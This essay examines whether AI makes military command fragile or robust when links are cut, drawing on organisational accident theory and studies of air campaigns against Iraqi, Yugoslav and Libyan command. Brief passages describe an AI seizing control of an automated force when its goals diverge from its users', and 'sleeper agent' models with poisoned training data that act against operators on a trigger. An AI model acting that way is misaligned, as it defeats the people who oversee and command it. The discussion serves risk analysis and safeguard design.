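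Perrow's argument about who should be in charge matters most for command, and *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) applies it to military AI. Perrow argued that tightly coupled systems need central control, because faults spread quickly and somebody must be able to respond for the whole system at once. If a system is complex, however, the people nearest a fault are most likely to understand it, so they need the discretion to act. A system that is both tightly coupled and complex needs both kinds of control, and Perrow did not believe an organisation could provide them together. He concluded that society should abandon some systems, including existing nuclear power plants.

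Suppose an AI system marks a friendly convoy as hostile. Only central headquarters can remove the mark from every screen before somebody shoots, but a lieutenant on a nearby hill may be the one who can see that the trucks are friendly.

However, cutting a link loosens the coupling, because a battery that has lost its data feed no longer receives the feed's errors. The accidents Perrow described are therefore most likely while links are faulty but still working. After a clean cut, the danger is instead that nobody outside the battery can correct its mistakes.

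### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick replied that some organisations run hazardous systems for long periods with very few accidents. They studied two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grid managers and firefighting teams. Dulac and colleagues list the traits that these "high-reliability organisations" supposedly share: leaders and staff agree that safety matters as much as performance, and the organisation learns from accidents and near misses, keeps plenty of redundancy, and is both centralised and decentralised. *High reliability organizations* (2019), a summary of this research, adds continuous training and the use of simulation to imagine failures.

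Their answer to Perrow's dilemma is that organisations can shift authority. Ding describes organisations that centralise or decentralise as the situation requires, and that let experienced front-line operators bypass procedures to keep the system safe. But authority also has to be returned afterwards, which is easy on a carrier, where everyone is on the same ship. A battery that takes charge of itself because it has lost contact cannot return control to its headquarters until the link is restored.

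Dulac and colleagues think the high-reliability researchers chose the wrong organisations to refute Perrow. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately uncoupled it, dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. The researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert flights. In war, the need for speed competes with safety. The researchers also described staff who know "almost everything technical about what they are doing", but nobody knows that much about a large language model.

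The same critics find Perrow too pessimistic. They argue that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considered, and that designers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Designers don't need to predict every accident, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing what will sink the ship. A fallback works the same way, so gunners who can calculate their aim by hand are prepared for a jammed radio, a bombed server or a cancelled software contract.

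### Sagan's test on nuclear forces

In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces. These forces seemed likely to support high-reliability theory because their crews were disciplined and intensively trained, and had strong reasons to be careful. The book covers the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning organisation NORAD, the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule in Greenland, and the nuclear alert of 1973, which made it possible to check how much the forces had learned from earlier mistakes.

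Sagan found many near misses. During the Cuban crisis, false warnings led pilots and radar operators to believe that the United States was under nuclear attack. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells his account of an Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base that was ready for a test launch when the alert began. The air force launched it during the crisis, although a foreign observer could have mistaken the launch for the start of a war. In another incident, an unstable pilot deliberately turned on both arming switches for his aircraft's nuclear bombs.

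Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this record better. Cover-ups and internal politics had kept the forces from learning, and he credited individuals' common sense, more than the safety system, with preventing war. A high-reliability theorist could answer that there was no accidental war even though a great deal went wrong. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns against taking comfort from that. It compares this reasoning to that of a turkey before Thanksgiving that expects to be fed tomorrow because it always has been.

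These findings apply only partly to AI in command. Maven is in daily use, so its users will find everyday faults much sooner than missile crews could find flaws in a procedure for nuclear war. But a total loss of links in a major war is about as rare as a nuclear alert, and armed forces are secretive about both.

### Faults that somebody already knew about

Ding criticises both theories for concentrating on what happens after a system reaches the troops, when contractors have usually already made the important safety decisions. Under the traditional "waterfall" method, contractors write the requirements, design the software, build it, and only then test it with users, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Confusing screens and known faults remain, and developers never learn how soldiers use the system.

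He illustrates this with the Patriot missile battery that failed to stop an Iraqi Scud at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and a tenth has no exact form in binary, so a rounding error grew the longer the computer ran. After 100 hours the error was about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched for the missile in the wrong place. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

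Ding says better organisational culture in the army could not have prevented this. That seems too strong, since the army would have discovered the problem if it had asked its crews how long they left the computers on. But he is right that no surprising interaction was involved. The case is also a warning about isolated units, which are likely to run equipment longer than its designers expected and to miss updates that other units receive.

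The theories overlap in practice, as Ding's study of the USS *Vincennes* shows. In July 1988 the American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. According to one reconstruction, Aegis first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then switched it to a number entered by another ship, the USS *Sides*, and reassigned 4474 to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. When the crew asked about track 4474, the computer gave them data on the American aircraft.

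If that reconstruction is right, this was close to a normal accident, and it could not have happened without a working link between the two ships. A high-reliability theorist would look at the crew, who had little experience of using Aegis under pressure. One officer directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen. Ding goes back to the 1970s, when Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, argued for a display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He lost the argument, so the crew had to work this out in combat by comparing altitude readings. The 153-page official report never mentions RCA.

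Ding's remedy is to keep developers in touch with users and revise software often, as Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit, did with programs used in the 2021 Kabul airlift. In a war against command systems, this adds another link that the enemy can cut. The soldiers in Probasco's account needed their developers when the weather changed. A unit that relies on frequent fixes will stop getting them when it loses its network.

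### The case that AI makes command fragile

Simpson and colleagues describe a "fragility trap", in which a military becomes faster in familiar situations but more exposed to unfamiliar ones as it hands more of its judgement to AI. They ask whether a command system should use deadly force automatically when its predictions are 99 per cent confident. If it made 100 such decisions and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

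Even the 99 per cent may be wrong, because it comes from the model's picture of the world. Wars between major powers are rare, so developers have to supplement real data with simulations, which contain assumptions about how the enemy will fight. If the enemy does something new, the model may classify it as something familiar. Regular retraining helps with gradual change but not with events that have never happened, and a cut-off unit's model stops receiving updates.

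Simpson and colleagues compare the worst outcome to stock-market "flash crashes", in which trading programs react to one another too quickly for people to intervene. Two highly automated armies might start a major war in the same way. Vuletić (2026), in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, adds that an enemy could start such a chain of reactions by slightly distorting the data behind an automated warning. Neither paper tests its argument, and Vuletić says his findings are theoretical.

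The trap is probably less severe than it looked when Simpson and colleagues wrote in 2021. The gap between the two commanders in Ullah and colleagues' simulation suggests that more capable models handle bad information better. But an enemy can still look for situations that a model handles badly. Simpson and colleagues would let AI take full control where delay is fatal, as in defence against a salvo of hypersonic missiles, but require people to approve attacks. They would also subject the system to small deliberate shocks so that it learns from them before a war.

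Jacquelyn Schneider (2016) argues in *Digitally-Enabled Warfare* that software can make a force vulnerable even when it works perfectly. She distinguishes digitally enabled forces, which use networks but can fight without them, from digitally dependent ones, which cannot. Her example is the SA-3, an old Soviet-designed air-defence missile. Its makers advertised a kill probability of 0.5 for the analogue version and 0.72 to 0.99 for a digital upgrade. The upgrade needs less operator training and can take targets from other radars, but an enemy can attack it through the network. Operators who have only used the digital display may also lack the skill to recognise a false picture and override it.

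Schneider calls this the capability-vulnerability paradox, and thinks it gives both sides a reason to strike first. The weaker side's best chance is to cripple the stronger side's networks at the outset. Knowing this, the stronger side may attack first to protect the networks it cannot fight without. She compares this to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor, when an American oil embargo threatened to immobilise the Japanese navy.

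A fallback reduces that incentive, as the nine invented batteries illustrate. Suppose two such forces face each other, and whichever attacks first can disable the other's central AI system. If manual skills have lapsed on both sides, the attacker then handles 360 targets a day against 45, an advantage of eight to one. If both sides' crews have kept up their manual skills, the advantage is 360 to 135, or less than three to one. Similarly, the most stable force in Schneider's scheme has medium capability and low vulnerability.

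Schneider's argument depends on each side believing that a first strike would work. Ukraine's decision to put Delta's servers abroad makes that harder to believe, since a missile strike on them would be an attack on another country. An enemy could still try a cyberattack or target Starlink. In later work, Schneider suggests that centralisation and growing dependence on data are pushing towards instability.

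*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Stefan Torges, 2026) examines loss of control. Armies break a broad order, such as to take an island, into thousands of smaller ones as it passes down through each level of command. Officers and soldiers normally obey, but they can question an order that does not fit what they see, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. This limits how far a corrupt or mistaken order can travel.

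Torges argues that automation removes this protection one layer at a time. "Loyal wingman" drones directed by a pilot replace human wingmen who could have hesitated. A drone mothership that divides a mission among a swarm replaces the officer who would have done so. If this continued to the top, one person would direct a force of machines, and anyone who took over that position would control the whole force. The new controller could be a hacker, an insider planning a coup, or the AI itself if its goals differed from those of its users. The risk rises well before that point, as fewer nodes come to control a decisive share of the force.

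He proposes three kinds of safeguard, all adapted from nuclear command. They have different effects when links fail:

| Safeguard | What it requires | Effect when links fail |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Machines act only on authenticated orders | A forged order fails, but machines that need a fresh order stop |
| Containment | No node can reach too much of the force, and no single vulnerability is common to all of it | One lost or captured node affects only part of the force |
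| Soundness of command | Several people must agree to commit the force, or subordinates can refuse on narrow grounds such as legality | More people must be reachable before the force can act |

Requiring two commanders to agree makes an order harder to issue when links fail. If each commander is reachable 80 per cent of the time, and their links fail independently, both are reachable only 64 per cent of the time. But if either can order a halt, a halt is possible 96 per cent of the time. A force could therefore require two people to start an attack but only one to stop it. Torges expects commanders to welcome authentication and containment, which protect their control, and to resist checks on their own orders.

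No armed force is near the extreme case Torges describes, and nobody knows how often human refusal has prevented a disaster. Sagan's nuclear cases, in which Sagan credits individual common sense, give Torges's argument some historical support.

### The case that AI can hold a force together

Supporters of local AI point to the weakness of existing headquarters. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, told Breaking Defense in *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* (2024) that a typical command post survives for minutes on the Ukrainian front. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, describes Western command as "hub-and-spoke" and inherently fragile because a few central nodes process the information. Chinese doctrine aims to break the connections to those nodes.

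Kaushal expects AI to move processing and many important decisions towards the front. A small command post with planning software could coordinate a complex operation without the large staff that makes a headquarters easy to find. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* recommends smaller AI-enabled staffs for the same reason. Kott says software could also route messages around jammed relays and hold back video so that target coordinates get through. That would help as long as the radios could still work without the software.

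This follows a broader American tradition. *Mosaic Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, proposes using AI and autonomous systems to go beyond modest variations on existing tactics. The related idea of distributed forces is to spread capability across many units instead of a few large ones. Another think tank, CNAS (2021), advised the Pentagon to stop pursuing a complete information advantage and seek "degradation dominance", the ability to operate well enough with damaged systems and better than the enemy can.

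All this depends on mission command, under which subordinates act on their understanding of the commander's aims. According to US Army doctrine, it requires competent units, a shared way of thinking about tactics, and mutual trust (quoted in Matei and Reed, 2025, *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*). *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) traces it to some German units in the two world wars, and NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command.

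Matei and Reed think AI suits mission command because it can condense a mass of reports into the few facts a junior officer needs. They want units to send detailed information up and commanders to send short statements of intent down. A unit that works this way should lose less when its link fails, since it was not waiting for frequent instructions. But they warn that the same technology gives senior commanders an unprecedented view of the battlefield, which tempts them to supervise every tactical decision. McGiffin has the same fear. Kaushal concedes there is a coherent argument for an all-powerful central commander, who can be very effective when everything works.

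AI could therefore centralise command or encourage delegation, depending largely on institutions. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) advises the US military to use AI in ways that build on mission command. China faces a harder choice, because its armed forces answer to the Communist Party and its own military writers complain that junior officers struggle with uncertainty. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) studied how China's choice might affect a war with the United States and found Chinese military writers torn over whether to delegate. RAND, which published the study, notes that delegation could make Chinese forces more aggressive and less coordinated in a crisis. A force that copes well with severed links may therefore be more dangerous to confront.

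The case for local AI rests mainly on expert judgement and demonstrations. The simulation in which defenders divided their tasks by auction offers some support, but its scale was very small.

### Where the two sides part

Some of the disagreement is about where the models and data are located. Schneider's dependent force sends its targeting and navigation work to distant data centres, while Kaushal's forward post does its own. Breaking Defense describes an intermediate case, equipment tested by the firm Royce GEO. It lets one person with a laptop, a battery pack and a Starlink terminal run object-recognition software from a pickup truck, but the satellite images still arrive over Starlink, so if the link fails, the AI keeps working on old images.

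How quickly that matters depends on the target. A vehicle that can travel at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 80 square kilometres ten minutes after the last picture, and about 2,800 square kilometres after an hour. A bridge does not move. Local AI without local sensors would therefore help an isolated unit much more with planning a route or a defence than with hunting mobile rocket launchers.

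A lieutenant can use a local model to identify the most important target, but the model cannot give her permission to attack it. Pre-delegation and the standing intent of mission command can both give that permission, though they assume a person who understands when the commander would want an exception. *Meaningful Human Command* questions whether every principle of mission command applies to machines. Much of the apparent conflict between Torges and Kaushal arises because Torges describes a force whose last humans are at the top, while Kaushal describes one whose humans are at the front with better tools. An army could build either with much the same software. Iran's decentralised command in the 2026 war is the closest recent test of delegation to people under attack.

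The hardest problem for the view that these systems are robust is that separate units may all run the same model. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls this "algorithmic monoculture" and argues that forces which share a model will all miss the same things. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) notes that US Central Command relied on one model, Anthropic's Claude, in the war with Iran, before Maven changed suppliers. An enemy could also introduce the shared fault deliberately. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns of poisoned training data and of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally in tests but act against their operators when a particular trigger appears.

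Suppose ten brigades each have a 5 per cent chance of falling for a new kind of decoy. If their models fail independently, the chance that five or more brigades fall for it at once is about 1 in 16,000. If they all use one model that fails everywhere in the same way, the chance is 1 in 20, and all ten fall for it together. The average number of brigades fooled is the same in both cases, but when all ten share the error, no neighbouring brigade is left to notice it.

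Giving each brigade its own copy of the model protects against severed links but not against faults in the model, because a local copy has the same faults as a central one and an isolated brigade cannot download the correction. Buying from several suppliers should help, although models trained on similar data may still make the same mistakes. Using the same model also has an advantage, since two battalions that cannot communicate are more likely to make compatible plans if their software works the same way. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend an analogue fallback, which fails for different reasons than the model does.

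Several observations would help to settle the dispute:

| In dispute | Would tell for fragility | Would tell for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Models and data | After a few days without links, units with local AI do no better than units that never had it | They still do better |
| Authority | Isolated units wait for orders, or keep attacking after the reason to attack has gone | They pursue the commander's aim and stop when the conditions for stopping arise |
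| Shared models | Many units make the same mistake at the same time | Mistakes differ, and neighbouring units catch them |

An exercise could produce all of these, but it would have to cut the central system as well as a few radios, and last long enough for the data to go stale. It would also have to surprise people. Ding reports that when the US Navy tested Aegis before the *Vincennes* disaster, threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell an attack was about to begin when aircraft left the test range. The crews could work out the attack's general direction, timing and type in advance.

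## Evaluations of air campaigns against command, 1991–2011

Wars include surprises that exercises lack. Between 1991 and 2011 the United States and its allies bombed leaders, headquarters and communications in Iraq, Yugoslavia and Libya. Researchers later studied strike records, interviewed officials from the losing side and, after 2003, read captured Iraqi files. None of the Iraqi, Yugoslav or Libyan forces relied on AI, but all of them had distant units that depended on a capital for orders, and the United States and its allies tried to cut those units off.

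### Paralysis as a plan

Much of the thinking behind the 1991 campaign came from John Warden, a US Air Force colonel who described an enemy state as five rings. The leadership is at the centre, surrounded by what he called organic essentials, such as electricity and oil, then transport and most industry, then the population, and finally the armed forces. Armies had always had to start from the outside, but aircraft could fly over the enemy's troops and attack the centre directly. Warden compared the leadership to the brain in a body, and to the sun, without which the planets would fly off into space. He thought armed forces without the support of the inner rings would be a "useless appendage".

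The theory holds that bombing can win in two ways. It may persuade leaders to give in, since only they can make concessions, or it may leave them unable to act, which Warden called strategic paralysis. He thought leaders had become hard to kill, but their communications had become more important and open to attack. Speed also mattered, because a country that loses its electricity in days has less chance to adapt than one that loses it over years.

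These two routes can conflict. A ruler who cannot reach his army cannot order it to stop, so a campaign that isolates him completely may prevent the concession the attacker wants.

The comparison with a brain also has a weakness, because a division that loses contact with the capital, unlike a heart cut off from the brain, still has a general. Warden held that each part of a system is a smaller system with its own centre. Whether an isolated division keeps working therefore depends on what its general knows and what he may decide, which the five rings do not describe. In terms of the network models, Warden planned to attack the hubs and assumed that the outlying nodes could do little without them.

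### Iraq in 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition went to war in January 1991 to drive it out. Part of the Air Staff in the Pentagon had written the basis of the air plan in ten days, according to Davis's official history, *On Target* (2002). In September 1990 the planners still hoped to kill Saddam Hussein and bring down his government, but they soon dropped this as an explicit aim. President George H. W. Bush did not support an open attempt to kill Saddam, and the planners believed that he seldom slept in one place for more than a few nights. They settled for disrupting his government, though they still hoped to cut Baghdad off from the army in Kuwait.

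Over 43 days the coalition made nearly 850 strikes on leadership and communications targets, 480 of them with precision-guided weapons. The list of leadership targets grew from 33 to 44, and the list of communications targets from 56 to 146.

The list of communications targets grew so much because the early strikes did not have the intended effect. Western firms had built much of Iraq's telephone system, so the planners knew, for example, that one Baghdad exchange kept its switching equipment on the top two floors. Stealth aircraft hit those floors. But by the end of the second week, analysts could see that the national network had not collapsed. The planners moved on to cable vaults, relay stations along an oil pipeline, and two Baghdad bridges that they believed carried fibre-optic cables across the Tigris. They were still proposing new targets in the week before the ground offensive.

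Gilster (1996), in *Desert Storm*, calls the Gulf War Air Power Survey probably the most comprehensive evaluation of air power in that war. The secretary of the Air Force commissioned the survey, and Eliot Cohen of Johns Hopkins University directed it. The survey team concluded that the bombing had neither paralysed nor broken the regime by the time the ground offensive began on 24 February. A damage assessment from just before that date listed about 45 leadership and communications targets as still working. Saddam was alive and in power, and his speeches were broadcast on the radio throughout the war. A captive American television reporter heard his guards listening to them. On 25 February Saddam apparently managed to send his forces in Kuwait a general order to withdraw.

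### Why the orders still got through

Redundancy was one reason. Coaxial cables ran along the rivers from Baghdad to Basra, microwave relays backed them up, and fibre-optic lines followed the pipeline south. A bomb could destroy a relay station above ground and leave the buried fibre intact. The Iraqis also restored parts of the network faster than the planners had expected. Gilster found that countries attacked in earlier wars also came up with substitutes for whatever they lost. American air strikes on five telecommunications sites in North Vietnam in December 1972 caused only a few brief interruptions.

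The other reason was that the army needed very little from Baghdad. It sat in trenches, and the survey team judged that a small fraction of Iraq's prewar communications would be enough to direct it. For illustration, if a network can carry 10,000 messages a day, a dug-in army might need 200 of them, while an army on the move might need 4,000.

| Capacity destroyed | Needed messages that arrive, dug-in army | Needed messages that arrive, army on the move |
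|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 25% |
| 98% | 100% | 5% |
| 99% | 50% | 2.5% |

The same damage that cripples an army on the move may make no difference to one in trenches. This fits the survey team's view that Baghdad probably could not have directed a long offensive against fast-moving opponents. An order to withdraw takes up almost no capacity. (The example assumes that the operators send the most important messages first.)

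The bombing was also meant to push Iraqi commanders off their secure cables and onto radios, where the coalition could listen to them. Before the ground war this mostly failed, because the commanders obeyed Iraqi security rules that forbade the use of radio. The coalition also had reason to leave some links alone, since it could not intercept messages from an enemy that had stopped sending them.

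A few small, mobile units were even harder to isolate. Coalition aircraft attacked circuits thought to carry launch orders to Iraq's Scud missile crews. Launches fell after the first week but rose again in the last weeks of the war. Gilster reports that the crews could come out of hiding, fire and hide again within minutes, and that 19 mobile launchers survived the war.

### The lights went out and the government carried on

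The attack on electricity achieved its direct aim, making almost 88 per cent of Iraq's generating capacity unavailable. The rest was in small plants that could probably supply only their own areas. Most of the damage came in the first days. Operators shut down some plants before bombs forced them to. The manager at Nasiriyah disconnected his plant on 19 January although it could still generate power, and Iraqi engineers said they took such steps to protect equipment or avoid further attack. American analysts later suggested that destroying as few as three big plants at once would probably have shut down the whole grid.

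The power grid therefore behaved much as the cascade models predict. The planners expected the failure to spread to the government, whose computers and telephones needed electricity, but the survey team found no hard evidence that the blackout hampered the leadership or turned the public against it. The planners knew that ministries and headquarters had backup generators and hoped that bombing the refineries would eventually cut off their fuel, but the war ended after six weeks.

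Civilians had less protection from the loss of power. Without electricity, Iraq could not purify water or treat sewage properly. Davis reports that Greenpeace attributed between 70,000 and 110,000 postwar civilian deaths to the war's effects on health, though he holds Saddam's government responsible for a substantial share of them.

### What the evaluators could measure

The survey team had aerial photographs, target files, a database of strikes, interviews with the people who ran the campaign, and reports from an international group that visited Iraqi power stations after the war. It had almost nothing from inside the Iraqi government, and concluded that it could not offer even a rough estimate of how close the strikes had come to paralysing the regime.

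The US Congress's audit office, GAO, faced a similar limit in *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), which matched the survey's records of strikes on 862 targets with the Defense Intelligence Agency's damage reports. The reports did not cover every strategic target, and GAO could not use them to separate the effects of different weapons on the same target. GAO did not try to determine whether attacks on strategic targets had done more to win the war than attacks on the army, because the data were insufficient.

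In terms of the ratio R(f), the evaluators had a fair idea of f, the fraction of links lost, but almost no idea of how well the Iraqi command performed without them. They counted a destroyed telephone exchange as a success even if its calls went by another route.

Analysts also dispute whether 1991 was a fair test. Arkin (1997), in *Baghdad*, drew on visits to the bombed sites and interviews with Iraqi and American officials. He counted only 330 guided bombs and cruise missiles on Baghdad in the whole war, and 18 days when none fell. In the first three days, stealth aircraft dropped six bombs on leadership targets in the city. The heaviest attack on such a target came on the last day, when 21 bombs hit the empty headquarters of the ruling Ba'ath Party. Arkin concluded that bombing the capital had little identifiable military effect.

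Warden's supporters can also cite those figures in his defence, since his theory requires a sudden blow from every side and the bombs were too few and too thinly spread to deliver one. In a related argument, Davis calls the 1,030 sorties against leadership and communications, about 8 per cent of the 12,630 flown against strategic targets, a small gamble of resources for the possible gain. He says that nobody can verify the result, and objects to calling a campaign a failure because it fell short of perfection.

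The defence is reasonable but incomplete, because some of the limits on the bombing would probably recur. On 13 February two bombs hit a bunker in Baghdad that American intelligence had identified as a command post. Families were using it as a shelter at night, and according to Iraqi sources 200 to 300 civilians died. Strikes on leadership targets dropped sharply for the next week, and the theatre commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, began reviewing every target in central Baghdad himself.

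After the ceasefire, Kurds in the north and Shia Muslims in the south rebelled. The government organised enough loyal troops to crush both revolts, which is further evidence that it was not paralysed. Gilster, following the survey team, concludes that Iraq's weak point was its army, which had taken about 70 per cent of the air strikes, rather than its political leadership.

### Kosovo in 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia in the spring of 1999 to stop President Slobodan Milosevic's campaign against the ethnic Albanians of Kosovo. In this case the leader gave in, on 3 June, and Hosmer (2001) examines why in *The Conflict Over Kosovo*, a study for RAND. He drew partly on testimony from Milosevic and officials who had dealt with him, the kind of evidence the evaluators of 1991 lacked.

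He concludes that the growing damage to Serbia's infrastructure made both the public and officials want to end the war. Milosevic also believed that if he refused the terms NATO offered on 2 June, the bombing would become massively destructive and threaten his hold on power. Damage to his army mattered little. Its tanks, artillery and troops survived largely intact, and the forces in Kosovo carried out most of their missions.

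Milosevic was frightened, but he could still compare the terms with what he expected to follow a refusal, and he could order his troops to leave Kosovo once he had decided. If NATO had cut him off from his troops in May, his acceptance in June would probably have been less useful. His testimony should be treated with some caution, since a defeated leader has an interest in saying that he faced overwhelming force.

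Venable and Lukasik (2021), in *'Bombing to Win' at 25*, note that the expulsion of the people NATO meant to protect sped up after the bombing began, and that Milosevic moved towards a settlement only after NATO turned to targets deep inside Serbia. They add that diplomatic and economic pressure contributed too. Milosevic's troops in Kosovo had working links to their government and used them to carry out its policy.

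### Iraq in 2003

The 2003 war with Iraq initially seemed to confirm Warden's theory. The regime fell in less than three weeks, and an army of more than 350,000 dissolved. By the end of April, 109 American troops had been killed in action. After the regime fell, investigators could ask the Iraqis what had happened.

Two American studies did so. For the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), a team under Kevin Woods spent two years studying captured documents and interviewing senior Iraqis. Hosmer returned to the subject in a 2007 RAND study, based mainly on interviews and interrogations of former officials.

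The strikes on the leadership did not achieve what their planners hoped for. The war opened with an attempt to kill Saddam, but he survived and stayed in Baghdad until 10 April, when he no longer had any forces there to command. According to RAND, he was hard to hit because he moved often, worked from safe houses, refused to use the telephone and told very few people where he was. RAND also thinks his preparations against a coup made it less likely that "shock and awe", the simultaneous bombing of dozens of leadership sites, would bring down the regime.

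Saddam's precautions against his own generals caused much of the disruption to Iraqi command that Warden had intended bombing to cause. He set up competing military organisations with separate chains of command and gave key posts to relatives. He also restricted training, troop movements and even social contact between senior officers, because he feared a coup more than an invasion.

The commander of the Republican Guard's II Corps, responsible for more than 70,000 men, described the result to the Joint Center's interviewers. From January 2003 he kept asking which defence plan he should prepare and got confusing or partial answers. In the week before the war, headquarters moved two Guard divisions without telling him, which upset his plans. About three days before the invasion he found the Guard's chief of staff and his officers reading the news on the internet. By then he had deployed his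 troops on his own responsibility, although moving even one tank out of barracks counted as a crime. He invited security officials to his planning meetings so that nobody in Baghdad would suspect a plot, but they reported him anyway, and he had to explain himself to Saddam's son Qusay.

All of this happened before any bombs fell. The telephones worked, but headquarters had nothing useful to say. As a sensible fallback, the corps commander also told his units to rely on wires and runners, use radio only in battle, and act freely if enemy patrols surprised them.

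Some orders did arrive during the war, and one did serious harm to the divisions that received it. On 2 April Saddam decided that the American advance from the south was a deception and that the real attack would come from Jordan. He ordered the divisions south of Baghdad to move north of the city, away from the American forces about to capture it.

Neither study estimates how much of the Iraqi paralysis Saddam caused himself. RAND gives four reasons for the collapse, any one of which it says might have ruined the defence: Saddam's misjudgements and his fixation on internal threats, a flawed strategy badly carried out, poor morale, and the coalition's superior weapons. It does not list the destruction of communications as a separate reason, though it counts a poor grasp of the battlefield among the Iraqi failures.

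RAND considers morale the central cause of the Iraqi army's collapse in 2003. Most soldiers left for home before coalition ground troops reached them, and many officers helped them go. Air attacks on the troops themselves contributed greatly to these desertions. Saddam's centralisation explains the missing plans and the lack of coordination, but it explains the desertions less well. Iraq was also highly centralised in 1991, yet the coalition took more than 85,000 prisoners that year and about 7,000 in 2003, when most of the army went home.

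The witnesses had reasons to blame a fallen dictator and to claim they had foreseen what happened, but documents from before the war support their main point. On 23 February 2003 the army's chief of staff ordered the forces in the south to prepare for attacks on the coalition build-up. The Joint Center found that the order contained many ideas but too little detail to carry out.

The collapse also left nobody in charge of the people who had weapons. Saddam's militias and foreign volunteers did most of the limited fighting. RAND found no sign that he had planned a guerrilla war, but his government had armed its loyalists and scattered munitions around the country, and thousands of trained men left the dissolving army. American planners had counted on Iraqi units and officials to help keep order, but none remained to do so, and an insurgency followed. Neighbouring Iran, which had watched the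 collapse, later adopted a more decentralised system of command.

The 2011 air campaign in Libya adds little evidence on this question. NATO bombed Muammar Gaddafi's forces and some of his command sites for about seven months, until rebels captured and killed him. Because the rebels fought on the ground throughout, the outcome cannot show what strikes on command would have achieved alone.

### Pape's argument and a reply

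The political scientist Robert Pape's 1996 book *Bombing to Win* sorts air strategies into four kinds, which Venable and Lukasik summarise. Punishment hurts civilians so that they press their government to stop, and risk does the same in gradually rising steps. Decapitation attacks leaders and communications, and denial attacks the enemy's armed forces and their supplies. Pape argues, against Warden, that only denial works, and that aircraft do it best alongside ground troops.

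He later gave reasons why more accurate bombs had not made decapitation effective. Hitting a leader or a communications network takes good intelligence about where the leader is or which lines are in use, and with bad intelligence a precise weapon will hit the wrong target. Accuracy was never the main obstacle, since leadership targets are usually few enough to destroy without it. Even a successful hit may not produce the political change the attacker wants, because nobody has a theory that can predict whether air power alone will force a regime to change.

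The Iraqi cases support the argument that strikes on leadership fail when intelligence is poor. The bombs that hit the Baghdad bunker were accurate but killed civilians, and stealth aircraft demolished a party headquarters after everyone had left. Kosovo is harder to reconcile with the argument that air power coerces mainly by defeating armies in the field. Milosevic gave way although his army was largely intact, and by Hosmer's account he was moved more by fear for the country's infrastructure and his own position than by battlefield losses.

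Warden replied in 1997 that Pape had neglected decapitation and cared too much about defeating armies, although many wars are about more than territory. Venable and Lukasik, historians who have taught at the US Air Force's staff college, object that Pape's categories overlap. A strike on a general in a bunker is both decapitation and denial, because he is both a leader and part of the armed forces. They also object that Pape credits bombing only if the enemy gives in well before complete defeat. By that standard the bombing of Germany failed, even though it made the ground war much easier to win.

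Pape judges air campaigns by whether a government makes concessions, but a commander may care only whether the enemy's divisions can coordinate a counter-attack. Strikes on communications could therefore help the commander without winning any concessions. The survey team's judgement that Baghdad probably could not have run a mobile offensive in 1991 is evidence for such a limited success, though Iraq fought a static defence, so that judgement was never seriously tested.

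### Applying the cases to forces that use AI

The Iraqi army survived the loss of most of its communications because it needed so few. An army that relies on AI to combine video, radar and intercepted signals needs far more. If such a force needed 9,000 of the 10,000 daily messages in the invented network, it would run short once the attacker had destroyed more than a tenth of the capacity, and with 90 per cent gone it would get only 11 per cent of what it needed. The difference is even larger with real data, since one second of drone video at 2 megabits per second takes up as much capacity as 1,250 orders of 200 characters each. A network in the state Iraq's was in by late February 1991 might still carry an order to retreat or cease fire, but it would be of little use to a central targeting system.

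Electricity could also matter more to AI-integrated command systems. Backup generators kept Iraqi headquarters running for six weeks, but those headquarters used telephones and a modest number of computers. No campaign between 1991 and 2011 tested whether generators could keep a military data centre running under attack.

Iraq's engineers also had time to repair and reroute, because the nearly 850 strikes were spread over 43 days, or about 20 a day, with long gaps between them. An attacker who could hit a command network at the pace Maven made possible on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, more than fifty times as fast, would come much closer to the sudden blow Warden wanted.

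The 2003 war is a poor guide to how machines would behave when cut off from command. Iraqi units stopped fighting largely because their soldiers saw no reason to die for Saddam and went home. A drone cannot desert, and one programmed to continue its task when it loses its link will do so however hopeless its side's position is. A partly automated force may therefore fight on longer after losing its leaders than the Iraqi army did.

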